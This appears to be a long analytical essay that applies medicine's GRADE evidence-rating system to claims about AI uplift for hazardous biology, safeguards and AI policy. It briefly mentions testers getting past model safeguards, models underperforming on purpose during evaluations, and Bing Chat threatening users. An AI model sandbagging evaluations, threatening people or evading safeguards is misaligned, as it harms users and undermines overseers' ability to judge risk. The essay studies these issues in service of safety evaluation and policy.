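Without AI, about 66 in every 1,000 novices would complete the core tasks. Multiplying this by the risk ratio gives 52 in 1,000 with AI. The two ends of the confidence interval give 16 and 172. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices much worse, but also with more than 100 extra successes per 1,000. (These figures treat the 66 as exact. Calculating the difference directly from the two groups gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which still includes an increase of more than 5 points.)

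The result depends on only nine successes. If three more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 9.1% to 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With the much lower success rate they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size would have about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

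The researchers also combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, but they chose it after seeing how few people succeeded. They describe the likely effect as modest and consider effects above 2.6-fold unlikely. That limit is useful to know, but a 2.6-fold increase would still be worrying.

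### Rating the evidence

The laboratory trial was randomised, so its evidence starts at high certainty. Since the estimated effect is below the 5-point threshold, the statement to rate is that AI makes little or no difference.

**Risk of bias.** The trial was well run. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The participants unavoidably did. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures unless they had already succeeded. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, but did so before learning which results came from which group.

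Raters should look especially hard for flaws that could hide a real effect, because in an uplift trial such flaws make the AI model look safer. In a drug trial they usually make the drug look worse, so its manufacturer has a reason to avoid them. For example, people in an uplift trial's internet group might secretly use AI, which would bring the two groups' results closer together. Four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. There is no strong reason to lower the rating.

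**Inconsistency.** GRADE lowers the rating for differences between studies only if nobody can explain them. The two studies seem to contradict each other, but one obvious explanation is that answering a question about biology is easier than doing the work. Raters would therefore treat these as separate outcomes and wouldn't lower the rating.

The evidence on computer-based work would get its own rating, and its risk of bias is greater. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

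**Indirectness.** The volunteers weren't trying to hurt anyone and had a stocked laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment and carry out the whole process. But an attacker might be more persistent than a paid student, have more than eight weeks, or be better at using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. These differences don't affect the certainty of a claim about volunteers doing these tasks, but they lower the certainty of a claim about hazardous work by at least one level.

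**Imprecision.** The confidence interval extends well past 5 percentage points, so raters would take off at least one level. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that raters consider taking off two levels if they would describe the result with "may" instead of "likely". With nine successes, "may" seems right, although a more lenient rater could reasonably disagree.

The rating depends heavily on the threshold. METR (2026), a commentary by one of the trial's senior authors, uses 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The top of the confidence interval is about 11 points, so a rater who thought only 15 points or more would matter could leave the rating at high, at least for the trial's own tasks.

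**Publication bias.** Hong and colleagues published a null result from a registered trial, which is a good sign. But Zhang and colleagues mention that companies such as Anthropic run internal uplift studies, and earlier studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Nobody outside a company can tell how many internal studies it has left unpublished.

GRADE's usual suspicion of industry funding also needs adapting, because AI companies, unlike drug companies, benefit when an uplift trial finds no effect. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. Researchers might also withhold evidence of a large effect for security reasons. These are reasons for caution, but they don't prove that results are missing, so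 the rating stays the same.

Here are the ratings for three versions of the claim. The stricter rater takes off two levels for imprecision, and the more lenient rater takes off one.

| Version of the claim | Indirectness | Stricter rater | More lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models made little difference to volunteers' success on the core tasks | No change | Low | Moderate |
| Mid-2025 models made little difference to novices' ability to do hazardous work | One level off | Very low | Low |
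| A model released in late 2026 makes little difference to that ability | Two levels off | Very low | Very low |

*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists GRADE's standard wording for each rating. Moderate certainty goes with "probably", low with "may", and very low with "very uncertain". So a company could say that mid-2025 models may make little difference to novices' success on these tasks, but it should say that the effect of its newest model on hazardous work is very uncertain.

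A very low rating doesn't mean that the claim is false or that the model is dangerous. What a company should do in that situation depends on more than the evidence.

### When a new model replaces the tested one

The rating in the table's last row is lower because the evidence is about different models. Medicine occasionally has a similar problem. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from COVID-19, and WHO recommended them. The omicron variants then replaced the earlier ones. Laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much less effective at neutralising the new variants, but no trials had tested the treatments against them. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guideline panel decided the original trials were only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the treatments.

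AI models change much faster than that. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. Participants could use GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, but they had done most of their work with older models. The results came out six months later, in February 2026.

The age of the evidence would matter less if the novices had failed only because they lacked practical skill, which an AI model can't easily give them. But a later analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND suggests that bad advice also contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at one core task that began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as getting an early part of this step right, but the participants'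 notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked.

Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The comparison is rough, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

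This also complicates the explanation for why the two studies differ. If bad advice caused some of the failures in the laboratory, the gap between computer work and practical work could shrink as the advice improves.

Some forecasters expected slower change. After seeing the trial's results, a group of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave median forecasts of 7% for the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND analysis.

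GRADE lowers certainty when evidence is indirect, whichever way the error might go. With AI, the likely direction of the error is often clear, because newer models tend to be more capable. Evidence that an old model helped novices is therefore still informative about its successors, at least when their safeguards are off, while evidence that it didn't help goes out of date much sooner. Raters applying GRADE to a safety claim should state which models the rating covers and when the study took place, and should reconsider the rating when a substantially better model comes out.

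METR suggests running about two large trials a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the price isn't unusual. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than funding them. METR accepts that this schedule works only if companies can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, and if a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

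### Claims about safeguards

Neither study properly tested the claim that safeguards prevent misuse. The laboratory trial ran with the filters off, so it is more relevant to what might happen if the safeguards fail.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, which goes further than their evidence. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. That figure comes from an analysis of participants' written comments, and it includes everyone who gave no indication of trouble, even if they had trouble and didn't mention it. The study had only 57 participants, but this percentage and several others in the paper fit a total of 77, so the figure may count some people more than once. Most importantly, the participants were answering test questions, and nobody used the same models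 without safeguards for comparison.

Companies mostly rely on adversarial testing, in which skilled testers try to get past the safeguards. These tests usually have no comparison group, so GRADE would treat them like case series and rate their evidence very low. That rating is too harsh when the testers succeed, because a successful attack, like the colonoscopy injuries, needs no comparison group. If a tester gets a dangerous answer and someone else can repeat the attack, that is near-conclusive evidence that the safeguard can fail.

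When the testers don't succeed, the evidence is much weaker. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even the 1% limit assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers, but attackers can learn from one another, try new methods and keep going until something works.

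GRADE needs the most adapting here. Raters would have to set the starting level according to what the test found as well as how it was designed. They would also have to consider a different kind of result, because GRADE is mainly about average effects, such as how many deaths a drug prevents per 1,000 patients. A filter that stops 99% of people does very well on average, but the remaining 1% may include the most skilled and determined attackers.

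Researchers could get better evidence on the average effect of a model's safeguards by randomly assigning testers to use the model with or without them. This would show how much the safeguards reduce how often attacks succeed and how much time they add to an attack. A company would still need adversarial testing to look for the worst case.

### Benchmarks, experts and events that have never happened

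Researchers can't count AI-assisted biological catastrophes in a trial, because the trial would be unethical and no such catastrophe has happened. Raters have to rely on other kinds of evidence, most of which GRADE can accommodate.

Benchmarks are surrogate outcomes, like the heart rhythms that regulators once used to predict deaths. In early 2025, o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet that summer, novices who could use o3 were no more likely than others to complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

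A dangerous-capability evaluation of this kind measures what the model knows, not what a person can do with it. In the computer-based study, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. But a test with one attempt per question may underestimate what someone could achieve in a long conversation. Low scores used to provide some reassurance, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out much. Researchers would need several trials of models with different scores to find out whether higher scores predict more uplift, and so far there has been only one large laboratory trial.

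**Mechanisms**, or accounts of how something would work, have no level of their own in GRADE. Raters use them to judge whether evidence from one setting applies to another, as the WHO panel did with the antibodies. Guyatt and colleagues consider this less secure than direct evidence. Both sides of the argument about AI have plausible mechanisms. One side says laboratory work depends on practical skills that people can't learn from text. On the other side, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users. Examples can show that a model gives good advice, but not how often a novice could follow it, or how much the novice could have done without it.

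**Expert judgment** can be rated only after someone identifies the evidence behind it. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of guideline recommendations labelled as expert opinion, most of which rested on indirect evidence. The forecasting study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, is a rare test of experts' judgment about AI. In it, 77 people predicted the laboratory trial's results before they came out.

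| Median forecast of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and one trial can't establish who is better at forecasting. Still, the result suggests that a company shouldn't treat experts' agreement that a model is dangerous or safe as strong evidence.

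**Events that have never happened** are the hardest to rate. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed. They may have learned from the trial or just moved towards the group.

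Such a risk can be estimated by breaking it into parts, such as how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards and how many of those would succeed. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Schunemann, 2021) reports that experts at an international workshop agreed that GRADE's usual reasons for lowering a rating also apply to evidence from models of this kind. In *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, the reviewers started their rating from the lowest certainty among the model's main inputs. By that rule, an estimate of catastrophic risk would start at very low, because nobody has good evidence on how many people would try. More laboratory trials would improve one input but would not raise the overall rating.

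Because GRADE has only four levels, evidence on the risk of a catastrophe could get much better and still be rated at the lowest level. A reader who saw only the rating would miss the improvement.

The forecasts do help in choosing a threshold. Forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7% rather than 0.3%. If risk rose linearly with uplift, an extra 5 percentage points of success would add 0.1 points to that chance. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, that would mean 100 more expected deaths in 2028. These numbers are very rough, but they suggest that 5 points is large enough to matter.

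### What a ranking by study type misses

Ranking evidence by type of study is quicker than working through every GRADE question. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes what happened when Nesta, a British research foundation, tried this while building Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence for policymakers.

At first a language model gave each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't tell what they were based on. The team then had a model sort documents into types by reading their titles and abstracts. Systematic reviews get the most stars and expert opinion gets the fewest, and small causal studies lose points. Users can see each document's type and the reason for it. The best model chose the right type for 69 of the 90 test documents (76.7%).

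This is a sensible way to sort thousands of documents, but it would miss a lot of what matters for the claim about novices. Nesta scores randomised trials and quasi-experiments the same, so the laboratory trial and the computer-based study would probably start with equal scores. The computer-based study should then lose points for its size, but its abstract doesn't include the number of participants. Neither score would fall when a new model came out.

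A score based on study type also doesn't show whether a trial answered the question. To rate a group of similar policies, Policy Atlas starts from the best type of evidence available and limits the score if, for example, there is only one study. A large randomised trial would raise the score even if its result, as here, was compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

Some of the most useful evidence would rank near the bottom. Rodriguez and colleagues mostly read transcripts and notebooks, but their analysis gives the best reason to doubt that the trial applies to newer models. One tester's short report of getting past a filter would rank low too, although it could disprove a company's claim that nobody can. Nesta says that lower-ranked evidence, such as interviews about how a service works in practice, may be exactly what a policymaker needs. Policy Atlas therefore keeps such documents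 in its results and lets users decide how much weight to give them.

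## Recommending action when the evidence is weak

Nobody is very sure how much the newest AI models help novices with hazardous biology, but companies and governments can't put off every decision until someone finds out. Doctors are often in the same position. GRADE's rules allow firm advice on weak evidence in only a few situations, but medical panels give it much more often than those rules permit. In 2020, doctors argued over whether to recommend face masks before good trials existed, and much of the current dispute over AI rules is similar.

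### The exceptions GRADE allows

Panels that use GRADE should generally avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, this is because a panel unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms is unlikely to be sure that one outweighs the other.

GRADE's developers recognise five exceptions. The examples below come from *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) and *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021).

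| Situation | Strong advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to life, and weak evidence that a treatment helps | Use the treatment | The antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza, based on evidence from seasonal influenza |
| Uncertain benefit, well-established harm | Don't use it | No azathioprine with prednisone for a disease that scars the lungs |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Use the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics, rather than radiation or removing the stomach, for a lymphoma linked to a bacterial infection |
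| Good evidence that two options work equally well, and one might be more harmful | Avoid the one that might be harmful | No thyroid hormones for adults with a very mild thyroid deficiency |
| Modest benefit, and weak evidence of catastrophic harm | Don't use it | No testosterone for men with prostate cancer, because it might help the cancer spread |

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes such recommendations as suitable when a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. For example, a patient with avian influenza is quite likely to die and has no good alternative, so the patient loses little if the drug doesn't work. If antibiotics fail against a lymphoma, doctors can still try radiation.

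The last exception is the closest to what people fear from AI, but it applies only when some evidence, even if weak, points to the catastrophe and the benefit given up is modest. AI developers expect enormous benefits from their models, and GRADE has no exception for decisions that weigh a possible catastrophe against a possibly huge benefit.

### The evidence behind medicine's own advice

Most advice in cardiology doesn't rest on good trials, even though cardiology has more trials than most fields. People who compare AI policy with medicine may therefore overestimate how much medical advice is based on good trials.

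Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, counted 6,329 recommendations in American and European heart guidelines. Only 8.5% of the American ones and 14.2% of the European ones had the highest level of evidence, which means several randomised trials or one large one. Expert opinion alone supported 41.5% of the American recommendations and 54.8% of the European ones. The share with the best evidence hadn't grown since the previous editions of the guidelines.

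*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) later covered 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found much the same: 14.1% of recommendations had the best evidence, 46% rested on expert opinion, and 49% were in the strongest class. It also rated the guidelines on AGREE II's rigour items. Converted to the usual percentage scale, the scores averaged 59% for the American guidelines and 33% for the European ones, which is about the recalculated average for guidance on AI in medicine. Only two of the 47 European guidelines mentioned a systematic search for evidence.

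WHO often gives strong advice on weak evidence too. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers the WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE. Of their 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Chong and colleagues found the same for 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) in Irish national guidelines from 2019 to 2022, including 18 with no studies behind them. They cite lower figures for other publishers, such as 47% for the Infectious Diseases Society of America and 12% for UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook.

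Researchers have also checked how many of these recommendations fit one of the five exceptions.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations on weak evidence | Fit an exception |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| American cardiology guidelines | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| American cancer guidelines | 122 | 40 (33%) |
| Irish national guidelines (leaving out the 18 with no studies) | 78 | 55 or 57 (71% or 73%) |

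The Irish paper gives the two totals in different places. Half of the Irish guidelines were about emergencies, so the exception for threats to life accounts for most of the matches. But none of the eight guidelines stated that it was relying on an exception, so Chong and colleagues had to work it out afterwards.

Some of the other WHO recommendations weren't mistakes. In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) judged that 33 of the 160 had better evidence than the panel had stated, and that another 29 were statements of good practice, which don't need a rating. But they thought 73, or 46% of the 160, should have been conditional.

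In interviews reported in *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015), WHO panel members gave several reasons for making strong recommendations on evidence they had rated as weak. Some doubted that conditional advice was worth giving, or feared that people would ignore it. Some had political considerations in mind, and others were confident in the benefits despite the weak evidence. Anyone who writes safety rules for AI will be tempted to do the same for similar reasons.

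Yao and colleagues also found that 302 of the 354 strong recommendations on weak evidence in the American guidelines (85%) favoured an intervention, whereas three of GRADE's five exceptions are about avoiding one. Doctors seem to overreach mostly when they want to intervene. The problem was worse when panels relied on consensus. In cardiology, 56% of the consensus recommendations with weak evidence were inappropriately strong, compared with 31% of those the panels called evidence-based.

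### Face masks in 2020

When COVID-19 began to spread, no trial had tested whether masks protected the public from it. Trials of masks against influenza had mostly been small and inconclusive. In early April 2020, WHO advised against widespread mask use by healthy people, citing the lack of evidence and several possible harms. Two months later it advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading and people couldn't keep their distance, though it still said there was no high-quality direct evidence. The main change was in its judgment about how to act without such evidence.

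Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and colleagues had argued for precaution that April in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that a lack of proof should not delay protecting people from a serious threat. Masks might save many lives, the disease was spreading exponentially, and covering one's face was a small burden. Even a small effect on each encounter could add up across a population. On this view, waiting for trials was itself a decision that could lead to deaths.

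Other researchers, including Graham Martin at Cambridge, urged caution about masks. They worried that people who felt protected might keep less distance or wash their hands less, that the public would compete with hospitals for scarce supplies, and that rules would burden some people much more than others. They pointed out that precaution also applies to the harms of the measure itself. Many medical treatments, such as hormone replacement therapy, seemed obviously helpful until someone tested them.

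The first large trial of masks, in Denmark, was published in November 2020. Researchers randomly assigned about 6,000 adults to two groups and advised only one group to wear surgical masks outside the home. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the other group had been infected. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial also measured only whether masks protected the wearer, although much of the argument for masks was that they protect other people.

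A much larger trial in Bangladesh addressed this by randomising 600 villages, with about 340,000 adults. Free masks and promotion raised mask use from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. They fell by 11% in villages that received surgical masks, but cloth masks had no clear effect. This weakens the early case for precaution, which relied on homemade cloth masks to keep the policy cheap and leave surgical masks for hospitals. But people in the mask villages kept slightly more distance, so the feared false sense of security did not appear there.

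A 2023 review published by Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews, pooled these trials with older ones and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to respiratory illness. Many commentators took this to mean that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief called that reading inaccurate and misleading, because the trials had tested the promotion of masks and many participants hadn't worn them. In a Norwegian trial the following year, 8.9% of people asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of those who weren't asked to. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected what they reported.

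Masks probably help somewhat when people wear them, and policies that promote them have small effects that are hard to measure. This is less than the most confident advocates promised, but it doesn't mean governments should have waited for better evidence. The first trial took until November and settled almost nothing, and the Bangladeshi results weren't out until late 2021, when vaccines were already widespread in richer countries. Encouraging people to wear masks during that time was defensible even if the effect was small. The same weak evidence gave much less support to legally requiring young children to wear them all day for two years, which imposed different burdens.

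Acting early can also make it harder to learn whether a measure works. The Danish trial was possible partly because Denmark wasn't recommending masks to the public at the time, so few people in the comparison group wore them. According to *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines*, researchers do little to study a measure that is already in wide use and seems to work, so the certainty of the evidence stays low. This is one reason the paper gives for why panels give strong advice on weak evidence. A government that introduces a measure in some regions before others can act and still have a comparison group.

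### Should AI rules wait for evidence?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the problem of when to act on AI an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

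The dilemma is worse for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence on risks from future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They make no policy recommendations in their review, so they don't say which mistake would be worse.

#### The case for evidence first

Many people think acting too early is the more likely mistake. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on severe risks from advanced models, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

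In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers people use to justify precaution. They argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. A weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain can check how often it rained on such days, but nobody can do that for the end of civilisation. If a made-up probability can justify a rule, someone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify any rule.

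This is a serious objection to precaution in its simplest form, and GRADE partly addresses it by requiring some evidence that the catastrophe could happen. Costly rules also harm people, even if those people are harder to identify. Such rules may delay useful products, protect large companies from smaller competitors, or write into law a safety technique that researchers abandon a year later.

The demand to know the marginal risk before acting is harder to defend. The laboratory trial on novices and AI measured that risk for biology, but it couldn't rule out a large effect, and companies had already replaced the models it covered by the time the results came out. A government that waits for a precise estimate for current models may never act, whatever the true risk is.

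#### Who controls the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that a high standard of proof can stop governments from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to look too closely for problems, since an engineer's written warning may turn up later in court. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice to businesses on this point.

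They also describe other gaps in the evidence. Researchers can easily count openly prejudiced statements by a language model, but subtle bias is much harder to measure. Unprecedented disasters have no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Industry also employs or funds many of the people who study AI.

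Much of the argument's force comes from the history of other industries. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco companies shows that people can misuse calls for evidence, but it doesn't show that those who call for evidence about AI are wrong. The companies denied harms that researchers had already documented in large numbers of smokers, while some of the disputed AI harms have never occurred. Someone who opposed a useless rule in good faith would also ask for evidence.

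Casper and colleagues make a similar argument against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. They point out that five of the authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. The authors should have disclosed them, and readers can reasonably examine the argument more closely as a result, but critics still have to answer it on its merits.

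Casper and colleagues' best argument distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, although not always a decisive one, but it is a reason to adopt process rules because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, reports on serious incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

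#### Policies that produce evidence

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Even the 2024 article called for incident reporting and a registry, although it gave regulators no particular role in them. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track what happens once a model is in use, and legally protect independent researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they test whether its safeguards can be bypassed.

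They also favour measures that would be worthwhile whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. For example, suppliers of biological materials could screen their customers more carefully. That would make an attack harder whether the attacker used an AI model or a textbook, so suppliers could do it without first settling how much AI adds to the risk.

For more drastic measures, they suggest deciding in advance which evidence would trigger which response. A government might commit to requiring stronger safeguards if a repeat of the novice trial found, say, 25% success with AI and 5% without. Someone who expects that result next year and someone who thinks it will never happen could both accept the rule, because it requires no action unless the result occurs.

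### A cheap measure and a costly one

These arguments are easier to judge when applied to particular measures. A requirement to report serious AI incidents to a government office, set to expire after three years unless lawmakers renew it, would be cheap and reversible. A ten-year ban on training models more powerful than today's would be costly and hard to undo. Lawmakers could repeal the ban, but they could not recover the lost years of medical research or easily reassemble the research teams.

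| Argument | Temporary incident reporting | Ten-year training ban |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE's exceptions | Allowed, since there would be little to regret | Allowed only if some evidence points to catastrophe and the lost benefits are modest |
| Wait until the marginal risk is known | Don't adopt it yet, although the reports would help to measure the risk | Don't adopt it yet |
| Precaution | Adopt it | Unclear, because the ban could also cause serious harm |
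| Casper and colleagues' distinction | Adopt it now | Weak evidence may justify waiting |
| Policy should use evidence and produce it | Adopt it | Agree first on what evidence would trigger it |

Only the demand to wait until the marginal risk is known counts against incident reporting, and in this case it is self-defeating, because incident reports are a source of evidence about that risk. The real disagreement is about the ban. Precaution doesn't settle it, because a ban in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Anthropic cites this harm in arguing against pausing alone.

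Rough arithmetic shows why cost matters. The forecasters who predicted the novice trial's results gave a median 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of their first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $3 billion at the median, $50 million at the low end and $10 billion at the high end. A measure that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth between $5 million and $1 billion for the year. At a cost of $3 million, it would be worth having under any forecast in that range, but at $300 million the decision would depend on which forecast one believed.

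A ban would cost far more than $10 billion a year, so this risk alone couldn't justify it. Its supporters usually have a much worse outcome in mind, such as human extinction, and if the loss is large enough, the calculation favours a ban at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can check. Their objection matters much less for the cheap measure.

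But the calculation assumes that the cheap measure removes a tenth of the risk. Incident reports might remove none of it if companies file vague ones and officials don't read them. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring some extra companies to register their models "practically negligible", which is probably right for registration alone. But all 15 of their measures together would be a considerable burden, especially for a small company that had to pay for outside risk assessments. A government could limit the burden by starting with the largest developers and checking after a year or two whether it had learned anything new from the reports.

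Critics also fear that light rules will lead to heavy ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information produced by the light rules persuaded people that heavier ones were needed, which is how evidence should inform policy. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a new office also acquires staff and supporters who want it to continue. An expiry date makes the measure easier to reverse.

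Going ahead is sometimes the irreversible choice. As Bengio and colleagues note, a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards more easily. Suppose a company is unsure whether such a model would help novices make weapons. It could delay publication for six months of testing and still publish afterwards, losing six months' benefits, but it couldn't undo a release if later tests went badly. Here the "little regret" test supports a short delay even on weak evidence, though it wouldn't justify keeping the weights secret forever.

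## Standards of evidence in law and in proposals for outside audit

Some rules already require AI developers to produce evidence. The European Union and California require the largest developers to document how they handle severe risks, and six companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Only the EU's rules go into much detail about how good the evidence should be.

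| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No, but following it is one way to comply with a binding law | Yes | No |
| What do companies produce? | A safety framework, and a detailed report on each model | A safety framework, and a shorter report on each model | Internal controls, and checks on whether they work |
| Who sees it? | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
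| Is outside review required? | Usually | No | Yes |
| What is the standard of evidence? | Valid, reproducible tests using the best current methods | Statements must not be false or misleading | None stated |

### What the EU asks for

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary because companies can comply with the Act in other ways, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

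For each model, a signatory goes through roughly six steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.
2. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents, literature reviews or interviews.
3. It tests the model.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
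5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the previous steps, and goes ahead only if it is.
6. It reports all of this to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The tests must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. In GRADE's terms, a test without internal validity has a high risk of bias, and one without external validity provides only indirect evidence. Testers must also put at least as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would, and use methods that make it harder for a model to underperform on purpose.

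These rules would fill several of the gaps Reed and colleagues found in model reports. Under the Code, a company must describe its elicitation, provide at least five random samples from each relevant test, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

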